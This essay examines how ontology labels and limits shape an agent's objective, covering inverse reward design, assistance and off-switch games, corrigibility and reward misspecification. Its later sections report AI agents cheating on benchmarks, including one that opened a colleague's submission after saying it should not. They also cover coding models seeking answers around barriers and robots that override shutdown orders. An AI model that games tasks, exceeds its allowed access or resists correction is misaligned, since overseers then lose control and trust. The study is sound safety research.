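People can edit at least five things in an ontology that helps determine an agent's objective. These edits have very different effects, and the same person shouldn't necessarily be able to make all of them.

| Edit | Example | Effect on behaviour | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | The near store is closed | The agent pursues the same objective in a different way | An operator or a sensor, in most cases |
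| A belief label | Idle time changes from negative to neutral | A reward disappears, and the agent usually needs retraining | The designer, after tests |
| An allowable value | A machine's queue may hold four orders instead of six | Some actions become unavailable at once, if a separate program enforces the limit | The engineer responsible for the machine |
| The vocabulary | The ontology gains the concept "recalled order" | Often nothing, until someone connects the concept to sensors and rules | The ontology's maintainers, with whoever runs the sensors |
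| A trigger threshold | A jump of 20 vehicles, not 15, prompts a new goal | The agent reconsiders its goal less often | The designer, using the operators' records |

Edits to facts are the easiest to misjudge, because changing some facts, such as the list of emergency vehicles, can also change the objective. A practical safeguard would be to mark every fact that a reward or constraint uses and require a second person to approve changes to it.

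Adding vocabulary can also change more than the editor expects. Khandelwal and colleagues treat new types of entity as a separate class of edit that may need some retraining. In Ghanadbashi's model, a new concept with labelled properties could lead the agent to create a new machine state and derive rewards for it, even though the person who added the concept might have intended only to improve the records.

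Tightening an agent's limits can be harmful, so it may need approval just as loosening them does. The Pac-Man agent that had to avoid whole areas of the maze lost every game, and at a road junction, an agent that does nothing can be as dangerous as one that does the wrong thing. Operators still need a way to respond to an emergency, so a good compromise might be to let them impose a stricter limit that expires after an hour unless the designer confirms it.

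### Consistent rules and good rules

A reasoner can check some edits automatically. Suppose the ontology states that no property can have both a positive and a negative label. If an editor marks idle time as positive and forgets to remove the old negative label, the reasoner will find the contradiction. If the editor removes the old label, the ontology is consistent, and the agent will learn to keep machines idle. The reasoner cannot detect this mistake because it has no information about what the designer wanted.

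The Pac-Man rules provide a real example. Neufeld and colleagues proved that their basic set was consistent, essentially because it contained only prohibitions, which cannot contradict one another. The rules about avoiding whole areas add more prohibitions, so the same argument should apply to them. They make the game impossible to win because some of the food lies inside the forbidden areas. (The researchers made these rules too strict on purpose.)

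A search of the maze would have revealed that problem by showing that Pac-Man could no longer reach all the food. It would not have caught the milder rule about power pellets, because Pac-Man can still win in principle under that rule. Someone has to run the game to find out that Pac-Man wins only 13.9% of the time. A person must then decide whether the result is acceptable. For example, the vegan rule lowers the score by about 400 points a game, and neither logic nor simulation can determine whether sparing the ghosts is worth that much.

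Designers can't test every objective that an ontology might produce. With 20 properties and three possible labels for each, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. At one second per simulation, testing them all would take about 110 years. The labels also have no weights, so each combination can stand for many different objectives.

The number of likely edits is much smaller. From a given ontology, there are only 40 ways to change one of the 20 labels and 760 ways to change two. A team could simulate all 800 edits in advance and approve the ones that work, so that an operator could later make an approved edit without waiting. But the team would have to repeat the tests after each edit, because a change that was harmless under the old labels may be harmful under the new ones.

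## Treating a written objective as evidence of what the designer wants

Testing an edit before approving it covers only the conditions the team thinks to simulate, so the edited objective may still fail in others. On the fourth view, the agent itself should allow for this. It should treat any written objective, including one that a program derived from an ontology, as evidence of what the designer wants, and remain uncertain about what that is.

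### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a calculation. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so her reward leaves out lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through any lava it meets. But the robot can infer almost nothing about lava from the omission, because a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on every map Alice considered.

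The method has three steps:

1. The designer picks a proxy reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind.
2. The agent considers many possible true rewards and works out how likely the designer would have been to pick this proxy under each.
3. The agent plans cautiously wherever the plausible true rewards disagree.

The second step uses this likelihood:

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

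- w̃ is the list of weights in the proxy that the designer wrote.
- w\* is the list of weights in the true reward.
- M is the environment that the designer had in mind.
- ξ is a trajectory, meaning a whole path through M.
- φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's features, such as how many grass squares it crosses, and w\* · φ(ξ) is its true reward.
- E is the average over the trajectories that an agent would follow in M if it were optimising w̃.
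- β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. At zero, the choice is random.
- ∝ means "is proportional to".

A proxy is likely if it leads to behaviour in M that scores well on the true reward. The agent then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying this likelihood by P(w\*), its prior belief in each possible true reward, to get the probability of each one given the proxy.

Most of the computation goes into turning this proportionality into actual probabilities. The agent has to compare the proxy with every other proxy the designer could have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The agent can compare the proxy with only a sample of the alternatives. Or it can plan in M with the proxy, treat the resulting behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert, and infer the reward from those.

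*Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing* mistakenly describes inverse reward design as learning from an expert's demonstration, possibly because of the second shortcut, and objects that an expert may not be available. The method learns from a reward that someone designed and the context in which they designed it, so it needs no demonstration. The Dublin group's objection therefore doesn't apply, and the group's labels could serve as the designed reward.

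### Lava and caution

The experiments used a simulated grid called Lavaland. The maps the designer imagined were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. In the easier tests, the robot could recognise each type of terrain. In the harder ones, it received 50 numbers for each square and had no lava detector, and the proxy reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

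Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. They also did better when lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, which tests the kind of loophole that the boat in CoastRunners found. Both types of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The robots using inverse reward design faced a harder inference, because the proxy's behaviour now depended on the classifier's output. They had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that matched this behaviour and work out how uncertain to be about it. The researchers chose the proxies themselves, so the tests don't show how well the method copes with real designers' mistakes.

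Inference alone would not have kept the robots out of the lava. Unless it can learn more later, an agent that maximises its expected reward behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of the possible rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent learns from demonstrations that give no information about one square. Planning with the average reward, the agent values the short cut across that square at 8.0 and the way round at 5.2, so it takes the short cut. If it subtracts two standard deviations from the average to allow for its uncertainty, the value of the short cut drops to 2.7 and it goes round.

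The Lavaland robots instead planned for the worst case among a sample of possible rewards. This requires a reference point, because which reward is worst depends on where each one has its zero. The best reference point in preliminary tests was the average behaviour that the proxy produced in the original environment.

### A slow machine

In this constructed example, someone labelled machine working time as positive in the ontology when every machine in the factory needed 400 seconds per order. The factory then adds a slower machine that needs 800 seconds.

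An order arrives while a fast machine and the slow one are both free. A scheduler that takes the label literally earns 400 seconds of working time on the fast machine and 800 on the slow one, so it picks the slow one whenever it has this choice. The mistake matters most when orders are scarce, because under a heavy load both machines are busy anyway.

Now suppose the scheduler considers three possible aims, which it initially finds equally likely:

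- **Prompt orders:** 1 point for each order that a machine finishes within ten minutes of starting it.
- **Busy machines:** 1 point for every 400 seconds of machine work.
- **Low power use:** minus 1 point for every 400 seconds of machine work.

The designer could have labelled working time positive, neutral or negative. In the old factory, a positive label makes the scheduler process an order, and a negative label makes it leave the machines idle. We assume a neutral label makes it do either with equal probability. With β at 2, the likelihood formula gives these results.

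| Possible aim | Score with a positive label | Neutral | Negative | Chance that the designer picks "positive" | Scheduler's belief after reading the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt orders | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 67% | 47% |
| Busy machines | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 67% | 47% |
| Low power use | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 9% | 6% |

The label makes low power use an unlikely aim, but it cannot distinguish between the other two aims because they always gave the same score in the old factory. They give different scores with the slow machine.

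| Choice | Prompt orders | Busy machines | Low power use | Worst case | Worst case relative to the old factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast machine | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Slow machine | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Leave the order waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A scheduler that looks only at the raw worst case leaves the order waiting because of an aim to which it gives a 6% probability. The last column subtracts what each aim would have scored in the old factory, and by that measure the fast machine is best. A scheduler that uses this measure keeps to the kind of behaviour the designer wrote the label for, but loses a point if the designer really wanted busy machines.

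The scheduler can reason like this only if it has information that the label dates from when all the machines were equally fast. An ontology would need to store a description of the original factory with each label. Without that description, the scheduler couldn't determine whether the designer had considered slow machines and wanted them used.

### Assistance games

An agent can also keep learning about the aim while it works. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the robot does best by learning about it from the human's actions, and the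 human may do best by choosing actions that teach the robot.

Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny games of this kind, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without having seen the plan. A standard learning algorithm failed, largely because an assistant that doesn't yet know the plan mostly misplaces blocks, and so learns to do nothing. Their method trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to search through possible moves.

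With a simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built 3%. Real players rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. When a player broke one or two blocks that the first assistant had misplaced, the assistant often removed the other misplaced blocks itself.

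This weakens the objection that inferring aims takes too much computation, at least for tasks a computer can simulate many times. The general problem is still hard. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which the assistant sees the human's action but not the preference behind it. They give efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their guarantee holds only if the human also follows an algorithm, which a foreman is unlikely to do.

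Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of much easier games, which a robot can solve exactly after a single human action. They also show how ordinary inference can leave a person unable to correct a robot. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. The first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants the first shape but the robot gives it a probability of only 30%. The person puts a block at the side, which raises that probability to 46%, but the robot still finishes the second shape, and no other move by the person would have stopped it.

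A robot that expects people to choose informative actions would do better. Someone who wanted the second shape could have put the block on top to make that clear, so putting it at the side suggests they wanted the first. Other researchers worry that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to be informative. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control.

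### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study whether an agent will let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action but is uncertain of its value to the human, U. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off (which has a value of zero), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

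Suppose the robot thinks the value of its action, U, has a 60% chance of being 10 and a 40% chance of being −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human knows the true value and decides rationally, waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

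But people make mistakes. If the human in this example decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. This falls below 2 when e is above 40%, which is also the robot's chance of being wrong. A robot that was 95% sure of its action would bypass anyone who was wrong more than 5% of the time. That might be right for a self-driving car with a toddler on board, the paper's example, but it is dangerous if the robot's confidence is misplaced. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

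A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting files, which is written for either the old or the new version of the user's operating system, with equal probability. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the user knows which version the computer has.

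| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user should agree only on the new system, and the average payoff is 1. The pair can get 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the new code and runs the old code without asking, since the old code can do little harm. So even an assistant that shares the goals of a perfectly rational user sometimes does best by bypassing the user. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues also show that giving the user more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the best assistant defer less.

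A factory scheduler could easily be in this position, because it has readings from every machine while the foreman knows which customers are about to cancel.

### Aims that the agent has not considered

Uncertainty protects people only if the agent's list of possible aims includes something close to the true one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in which the list might not. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the human's preferences that only the human knows. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

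A robot with this error is still uncertain, but the risky action looks better to it in both cases. Nothing the human tells it will change its choice, not even an order to shut down. The disaster happens 5% of the time and subtracts 2.5 points on average, more than the robot can ever gain. The slow-machine scheduler has the same weakness. If the designer's real worry is the noise the slow machine makes at night, evidence about the scheduler's three aims will never reveal it, because none of them includes that noise.

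Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that inverse reward design cannot be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), assumes only that the agent has a prior and can approximately update it, but such a prior may still omit the true reward. Including more candidate rewards in the prior helps, but requires more computation.

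Carey suggests a simpler approach, in which engineers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human in the example can then get 0.9 points on average, but only if the robot cannot avoid situations in which someone could press the button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further and puts safety into separate objectives that take strict priority over the task. That makes deference less dependent on a correct list of aims, though Neufeld and colleagues warn that strict priorities can also lead an agent to neglect its work.

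*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more philosophical objection. Assistance games assume that a person has a utility function, a single scale that ranks all outcomes, and that the agent is unsure which one. If some values cannot be compared, no such function exists. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) responds within the same framework by allowing incomplete preferences, where a person ranks neither of two outcomes above the other. The objection probably matters less for a factory scheduler, whose designer can usually say which of two schedules is better, than for a system that has to weigh safety against privacy.

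### Asking instead of waiting

Caution can also stop useful work. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid lava, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They expected asking the designer to be an important part of the solution.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have since built an assistant that asks the user a question only if the expected improvement in its work outweighs the burden of asking (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*). It uses a language model to list what the user might mean and to simulate the user's answers.

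On a test of household tasks with simulated users, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often answered without asking first. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging when to ask, and generally asked less when they reasoned for longer.

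In the slow-machine example, the scheduler's expected score is 0.87 if it picks the fast machine without asking. If it first asks and learns the true aim, it can pick the best option for that aim, which raises its expected score to 1.40. It should therefore ask if the burden on the designer is worth less than 0.53 points. Since one answer would settle the matter for every later order, a factory should nearly always ask, but a traffic controller with an ambulance at a red light can't wait for an answer.

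## Do labels and limits capture what the designer wants?

An agent that can't wait for an answer has to act on the labels and limits it already has. These can be a poor guide to what the designer wants, even if every fact in the ontology is correct.

### What a label leaves out

A belief label gives a direction, but no weight and no point at which more stops being better. Machine working time, for example, has a positive label in the factory ontology. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, orders arrive at random and processing times vary randomly. If processing takes 400 seconds on average, an order waits an average of 400 seconds when the machine is busy half the time, 1,600 seconds when it is busy 80% of the time, and 7,600 seconds, or more than two hours, at 95%. The designer of a factory that promises delivery within an hour would therefore want its machines to be idle some of the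 time.

The label also doesn't show who benefits. *Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing* bases the labels on human experience, and explains that waiting time is labelled negative because of its effect on the agent's performance. But people in the same factory have different interests. The negative label on repair time suits an owner who wants the machine running again, but a mechanic may need that time to do the job properly.

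An ontology could hold some of this information. The label for a machine's status already depends on its value. A designer could similarly label working time positive up to 80% of the day and neutral above that, though someone would still have to choose the 80% threshold.

### Due date and priority

Some labels don't even give a clear direction. In the earlier example, three orders were waiting for a machine that needs 400 seconds for each. Here is the time each order has left.

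| Order | Time allowed from arrival | Waiting time so far | Time left | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 s | 200 s | 800 s | high |
| B | 3,000 s | 2,500 s | 500 s | medium |
| C | 5,000 s | 900 s | 4,100 s | low |

Taken literally, the positive label on due date makes the scheduler pick C, the order with the latest due date. The Dublin group instead applies the label to the orders left in the queue, so the scheduler picks A.

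In a third reading, the due date is a time on the clock, since Ghanadbashi defines it as the deadline for an order. B is then the most urgent order, because it has only 500 seconds left. If the scheduler takes B, then A, then C, it finishes all three on time, but if it starts with A, B is late. The same label and facts can therefore put any of the three orders first, depending on the reading.

Priority's negative label is surprising, since Ghanadbashi defines priority as an order's level of importance. The group explains that many high-priority orders can make processing more complex. If "minimise priority" refers to the queue, the scheduler clears the urgent order, A. If it refers to the order the scheduler picks, the sequence is C, B, A, which makes B 300 seconds late and A 400. A sales program using the same ontology could reasonably turn urgent customers away.

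Elsewhere in the thesis, Ghanadbashi avoids this problem with a rule that is as short as a label but specifies the direction. In an experiment on edge computing, where nearby servers process tasks for phones and other devices, the rule is that higher-priority tasks go first. Failed tasks fell by 25% overall. Among the most important tasks, such as remote health care, they fell by 73% to 83%, depending on the scenario's difficulty.

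### Votes and weights

Even if every label has one clear meaning, the agent still has to combine the labels. The published method does this through a vote among the learners.

In this constructed example, the scheduler has to send an order to one of three machines. Waiting time, setup time and failure rate all have negative labels. The designer would pay €1 to save a minute and €1,000 to avoid a breakdown, but neither figure is in the ontology.

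| Machine | Waiting time | Setup time | Chance of a breakdown | Cost to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 min | 10 min | 20% | €220 |
| Q | 11 min | 12 min | 2% | €43 |
| R | 12 min | 11 min | 1% | €33 |

The learners for waiting time and setup time recommend P, and the learner for failure rate recommends R. P wins two votes to one, although it is the worst choice and costs more than six times as much as R.

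Adding up the scores instead of counting votes doesn't solve this. The raw totals are 20.20 for P, 23.02 for Q and 23.01 for R, so P still wins with the lowest total. If the scheduler first rescales each column so that the best machine gets 0 and the worst gets 1, the totals are 1.00, 1.55 and 1.50, and P wins again.

To choose between P and R, the scheduler needs a measure of how bad a breakdown is relative to lost time. R takes three minutes longer than P but lowers the chance of a breakdown by 19 percentage points, so R is better if a breakdown is as bad as losing 16 minutes or more. Most factory managers could say immediately whether it is that bad, but they can't express the answer with a positive or negative label.

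The result of a vote also depends on how the ontology divides aims into rewards. When the scheduler chooses a machine, the factory ontology provides separate rewards for working time and idle time, which serve nearly the same aim. If each reward had its own learner, keeping machines busy would get two votes and reducing waiting time only one. A modeller who later split waiting time into "waiting at the source" and "waiting at the machine" would give that aim a second vote, perhaps without realising it.

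### What limits can do

A designer can set a limit without saying how bad a breakdown is. If the designer forbids any machine with more than a 5% chance of a breakdown, the scheduler can't choose P, and the learners then pick R by two votes to one. Limits work well when the designer knows of a specific danger and can say where it starts.

A limit turns a matter of degree into a pass or a fail. The constraint H(f) ≤ 0 treats an order ready a second before its deadline the same as one ready an hour early. The scheduler will tend to use up the spare time if it can gain anything by doing so. Similarly, a scheduler rewarded for busy machines will tend to keep each queue at its maximum of six orders, because a machine with a full queue is least likely to run out of work.

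Putting a limit exactly where the harm begins is therefore risky. Suppose the scheduler plans for orders to finish on their deadlines, and the actual finish times are normally distributed around the plan with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. Half the orders will be late. If the designer moves the limit one minute earlier, only about 2% will be late.

Limits can also push a problem somewhere else. If the machines' queues have a limit but the queue at the source doesn't, orders will pile up at the source. A harm that nobody listed has no limit. The factory ontology has no property for energy use, product quality or strain on the workers, so an agent that could also set the machines' speed might satisfy every label and limit while spoiling one part in ten.

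### Leaving out something that matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such an omission becomes harmful. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but names only some of them in the robot's objective. More of any attribute is better, but the attributes compete for limited resources. Formally, a state s has utility U(s) and is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where both U and C rise with every attribute.

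Their first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the person left out ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a named attribute.

The second result gives the conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any level, however low:

- For every level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
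- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

For instance, the first condition holds if U and C are sums with one term per attribute, the ratio of an extra unit's benefit to its resource cost shrinks towards zero, and that cost never gets close to zero.

Suppose a factory's manager cares about output x and quality y, each measured from an ordinary level. Extra care raises quality and reduces output by the same amount, so x + y ≤ 0. The manager's utility is U = −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, but the robot's objective includes only output.

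| Output | Quality | Manager's utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 2 | −2 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |

The robot's score improves at every step. The first step also helps the manager, so a short trial would make the objective look sound. After that, the manager's losses keep growing.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Whichever two attributes the designers include in the system's objective, the designers' utility rises at first and then falls below where it started.

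That example doesn't quite fit the theorem, because squaring makes a negative attribute count as much toward the limit as a positive one, so the robot gains nothing by pushing an omitted attribute below zero. Its best state has about 7.1 of each labelled attribute and none of the omitted ones, which gives the designers a total utility of 14.1, compared with 20 for an even split. Losses in a real factory are also bounded, since quality can't get worse than scrap. But a designer should still expect an omitted attribute to get worse whenever it competes with a labelled one.

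In one of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider, the robot keeps all the attributes omitted from its objective at their present levels, so any improvement in the objective is a real improvement. This is hard to arrange because the omitted attributes are often ones nobody thought of.

The other remedy is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself, since the robot could do enormous damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the next revision. In that worst case, the person does best to switch the robot off immediately. The remedy therefore also relies on the assumption that the robot wastes nothing, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for a named one.

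The person should then name the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", meaning the extra utility from a unit of resources. In the first row of the factory example, the sensitivity is 2.7 for output and 0.37 for quality, so the manager should ask for more output. In the second row both are 1, so the manager should stop the robot. If the robot moves slowly enough between revisions, each round leaves the person better off until the sensitivities are equal. With both remedies, the process reaches the best possible state.

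This supports changing an objective at run time but gives little support to the Dublin method, in which the agent derives the change from the ontology. The person in the model can observe that quality is falling and knows how much it matters. If the ontology has no property for quality, the agent won't detect the decline, however often it consults the ontology.

### When a proxy is safe

A proxy can leave things out and still be harmless. Skalse and colleagues, who defined the unhackable proxy, use the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. The robot's proxy and its owner each assign a value to every room.

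| Owner's values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Unhackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | no |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | yes |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | no |

With the second proxy, the robot prefers cleaning only the attic to cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. With the fourth, it prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are together worth 2.5 to the owner, to cleaning the kitchen, which is worth 3.

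The last two rows resemble labels without weights. Treating three things as equally important is safe for this robot as long as none of them is worth more than the other two together. A designer could quickly check a set of labels against this condition. The labels in the example with three machines would have failed, because avoiding a breakdown mattered far more than saving a few minutes.

In the general case, where an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are rewards that give every policy the same return. An agent's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Otherwise, the agent can always shift those frequencies slightly so that one return rises and the other falls. The result also holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

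With a finite list of policies, there is a safe proxy that differs from the true reward, provided the action frequencies of all the policies do not lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition as a small correction to the original theorem. But the theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists, and a designer who labels properties as good or bad may not find one.

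Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because a proxy fails even if the harmful change is tiny or no agent would find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test that compares the agent with a base policy, such as the system already in use. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs if the agent trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy.

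The factory scheduler passes that test on everything the Dublin group measured. Without voting, it beat the existing scheduler on all four measures. The group didn't measure energy use or product quality, so the scheduler might still fail on those.

### More capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a flawed reward. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. As the agents became more capable, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once its neural network reached a certain size.

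In one traffic task, the aim was to shorten journeys where a side road joins a motorway, but the reward was the average speed of the cars. Agents with small networks learned to merge their cars smoothly. Agents with larger networks stopped the merging cars altogether, which kept the motorway fast but left some passengers stuck on the side road. Tests of only the smaller agents would have given little warning of this behaviour.

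They sorted the flaws into three kinds. Some rewards had the right aims but the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one covered only part of the road network. As the agents' neural networks grew, the true reward fell for one of the four rewards with wrong weights and for three of the four that measured the wrong thing. The sample is too small to settle the question, and longer training also lowered the true reward for another of the rewards with wrong weights. Still, the results suggest that designers should worry at least as much about which properties they label as about how to weigh them.

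Those agents were tiny by today's standards. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent AI agents on tasks such as mathematical research, office work and coding, each with an opportunity to cheat. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. One agent had to design a protein as a test of its own ability. After seven of its designs failed, it wrote that it shouldn't read a colleague's submission, and then opened the file.

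Most of these tasks relied on expectations that any person would understand without being told, and a set of labels leaves such expectations out. Adding "Don't cheat!" or an instruction to work independently could reduce cheating considerably, but did not reliably prevent it. Older models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they found the opportunity. But the agent with the lowest cheating rate was a recent one, so greater capability doesn't have to mean more cheating.

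In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 difficult software problems after removing the solutions and blocking access to the internet. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. When one route failed, models often tried another that was further from normal engineering practice. The barriers worked, which supports using limits that a separate program enforces. But Gui had to anticipate each route, and the models kept looking for others.

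More training doesn't necessarily help. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models played simple text games with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. They often earned a high reward but did badly on the safety objective. Further reinforcement learning did not correct this in tests on smaller models, because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they had tried the safe one.

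These tests are all somewhat artificial. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an earlier study of specification gaming and considers it a reasonable measure of the behaviour, but is more cautious about whether the results apply elsewhere. The results don't transfer directly to the factory scheduler, which can't search through files and chooses among a few orders or machines, but they are a warning about giving the same labels to a much more capable agent with more freedom to act.

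### Reading and correcting labels

Supporters of ontologies can reply that every objective is imperfect, and that people can at least read a label. If a factory manager sees a negative label on maintenance cost and objects that it will discourage maintenance, someone can change the label the same day.

The contrast is with a learned reward model, a neural network that people train on their judgements of an AI system's outputs. Such a model can pick up the wrong lesson. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents its score as

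r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable an output really is, s is an irrelevant feature that happened to earn good ratings, and α is the share of the score that tracks q. An agent trained on r will pursue s as well as q. It may even produce fewer acceptable outputs than before, although r predicted people's judgements well during training. Nobody can find s by reading the network's millions of numbers.

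This is an advantage of labels, but the due-date example shows its limits. One manager might approve the positive label because customers like generous deadlines, and another because urgent orders should go first. Neither would discover the disagreement by reading the word "positive". A more useful entry would be "time left before the deadline, for orders still in the queue; €5 for each minute late, nothing for being early; on the customer's behalf". Anyone in the factory could dispute that entry, but it is very close to a handwritten reward, which is also readable.

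People also don't always have to read a reward to correct it. They can give a reward model test cases and check its scores, or give feedback on what the agent does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that rewards repaired by its method are not hackable in the weaker sense used in *Correlated Proxies*.

No published study seems to have tested whether people are better at correcting labels than other kinds of reward. The Dublin group leaves the effects of a wrong label to future work.

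Researchers could test this without much difficulty by planting the same mistakes in a set of labels, a handwritten formula and a learned reward model, then asking factory managers to find and fix them. They would need to train a scheduler on each corrected version, because a manager might confidently change a label from "positive" to "negative" and the scheduler might still put the orders in the wrong sequence.

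## What happens when the ontology is wrong, incomplete or out of date?

The scheduler in the due-date example could go wrong even though all its facts were correct. Real ontologies also contain false facts, lack true ones and become outdated when the field changes. Ghanadbashi acknowledges that OntoDeM's performance depends on how accurate and complete its ontology is, and leaves studying this to future work. Research on other agents suggests that the harm from such flaws depends heavily on what the agent uses the knowledge for.

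### One graph, three uses

In *The Mechanism Matters*, Mohammed Sameer Syed tested this with an agent that has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. The agent earns a reward only at the goal. Syed gave it a knowledge graph with three facts that matter for the task: the agent can pick up keys, keys open doors, and a door blocks the way to the goal. Because the graph was artificial, Syed could delete or falsify these facts without changing the rest.

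Different versions of the agent used the graph in different ways:

- as extra inputs, such as whether the agent is carrying a key;
- as a potential for reward shaping, which rises when the agent is carrying a key or can see an open door or the goal;
- as an action mask, which can disable picking up or opening an object that the graph doesn't list as suitable.

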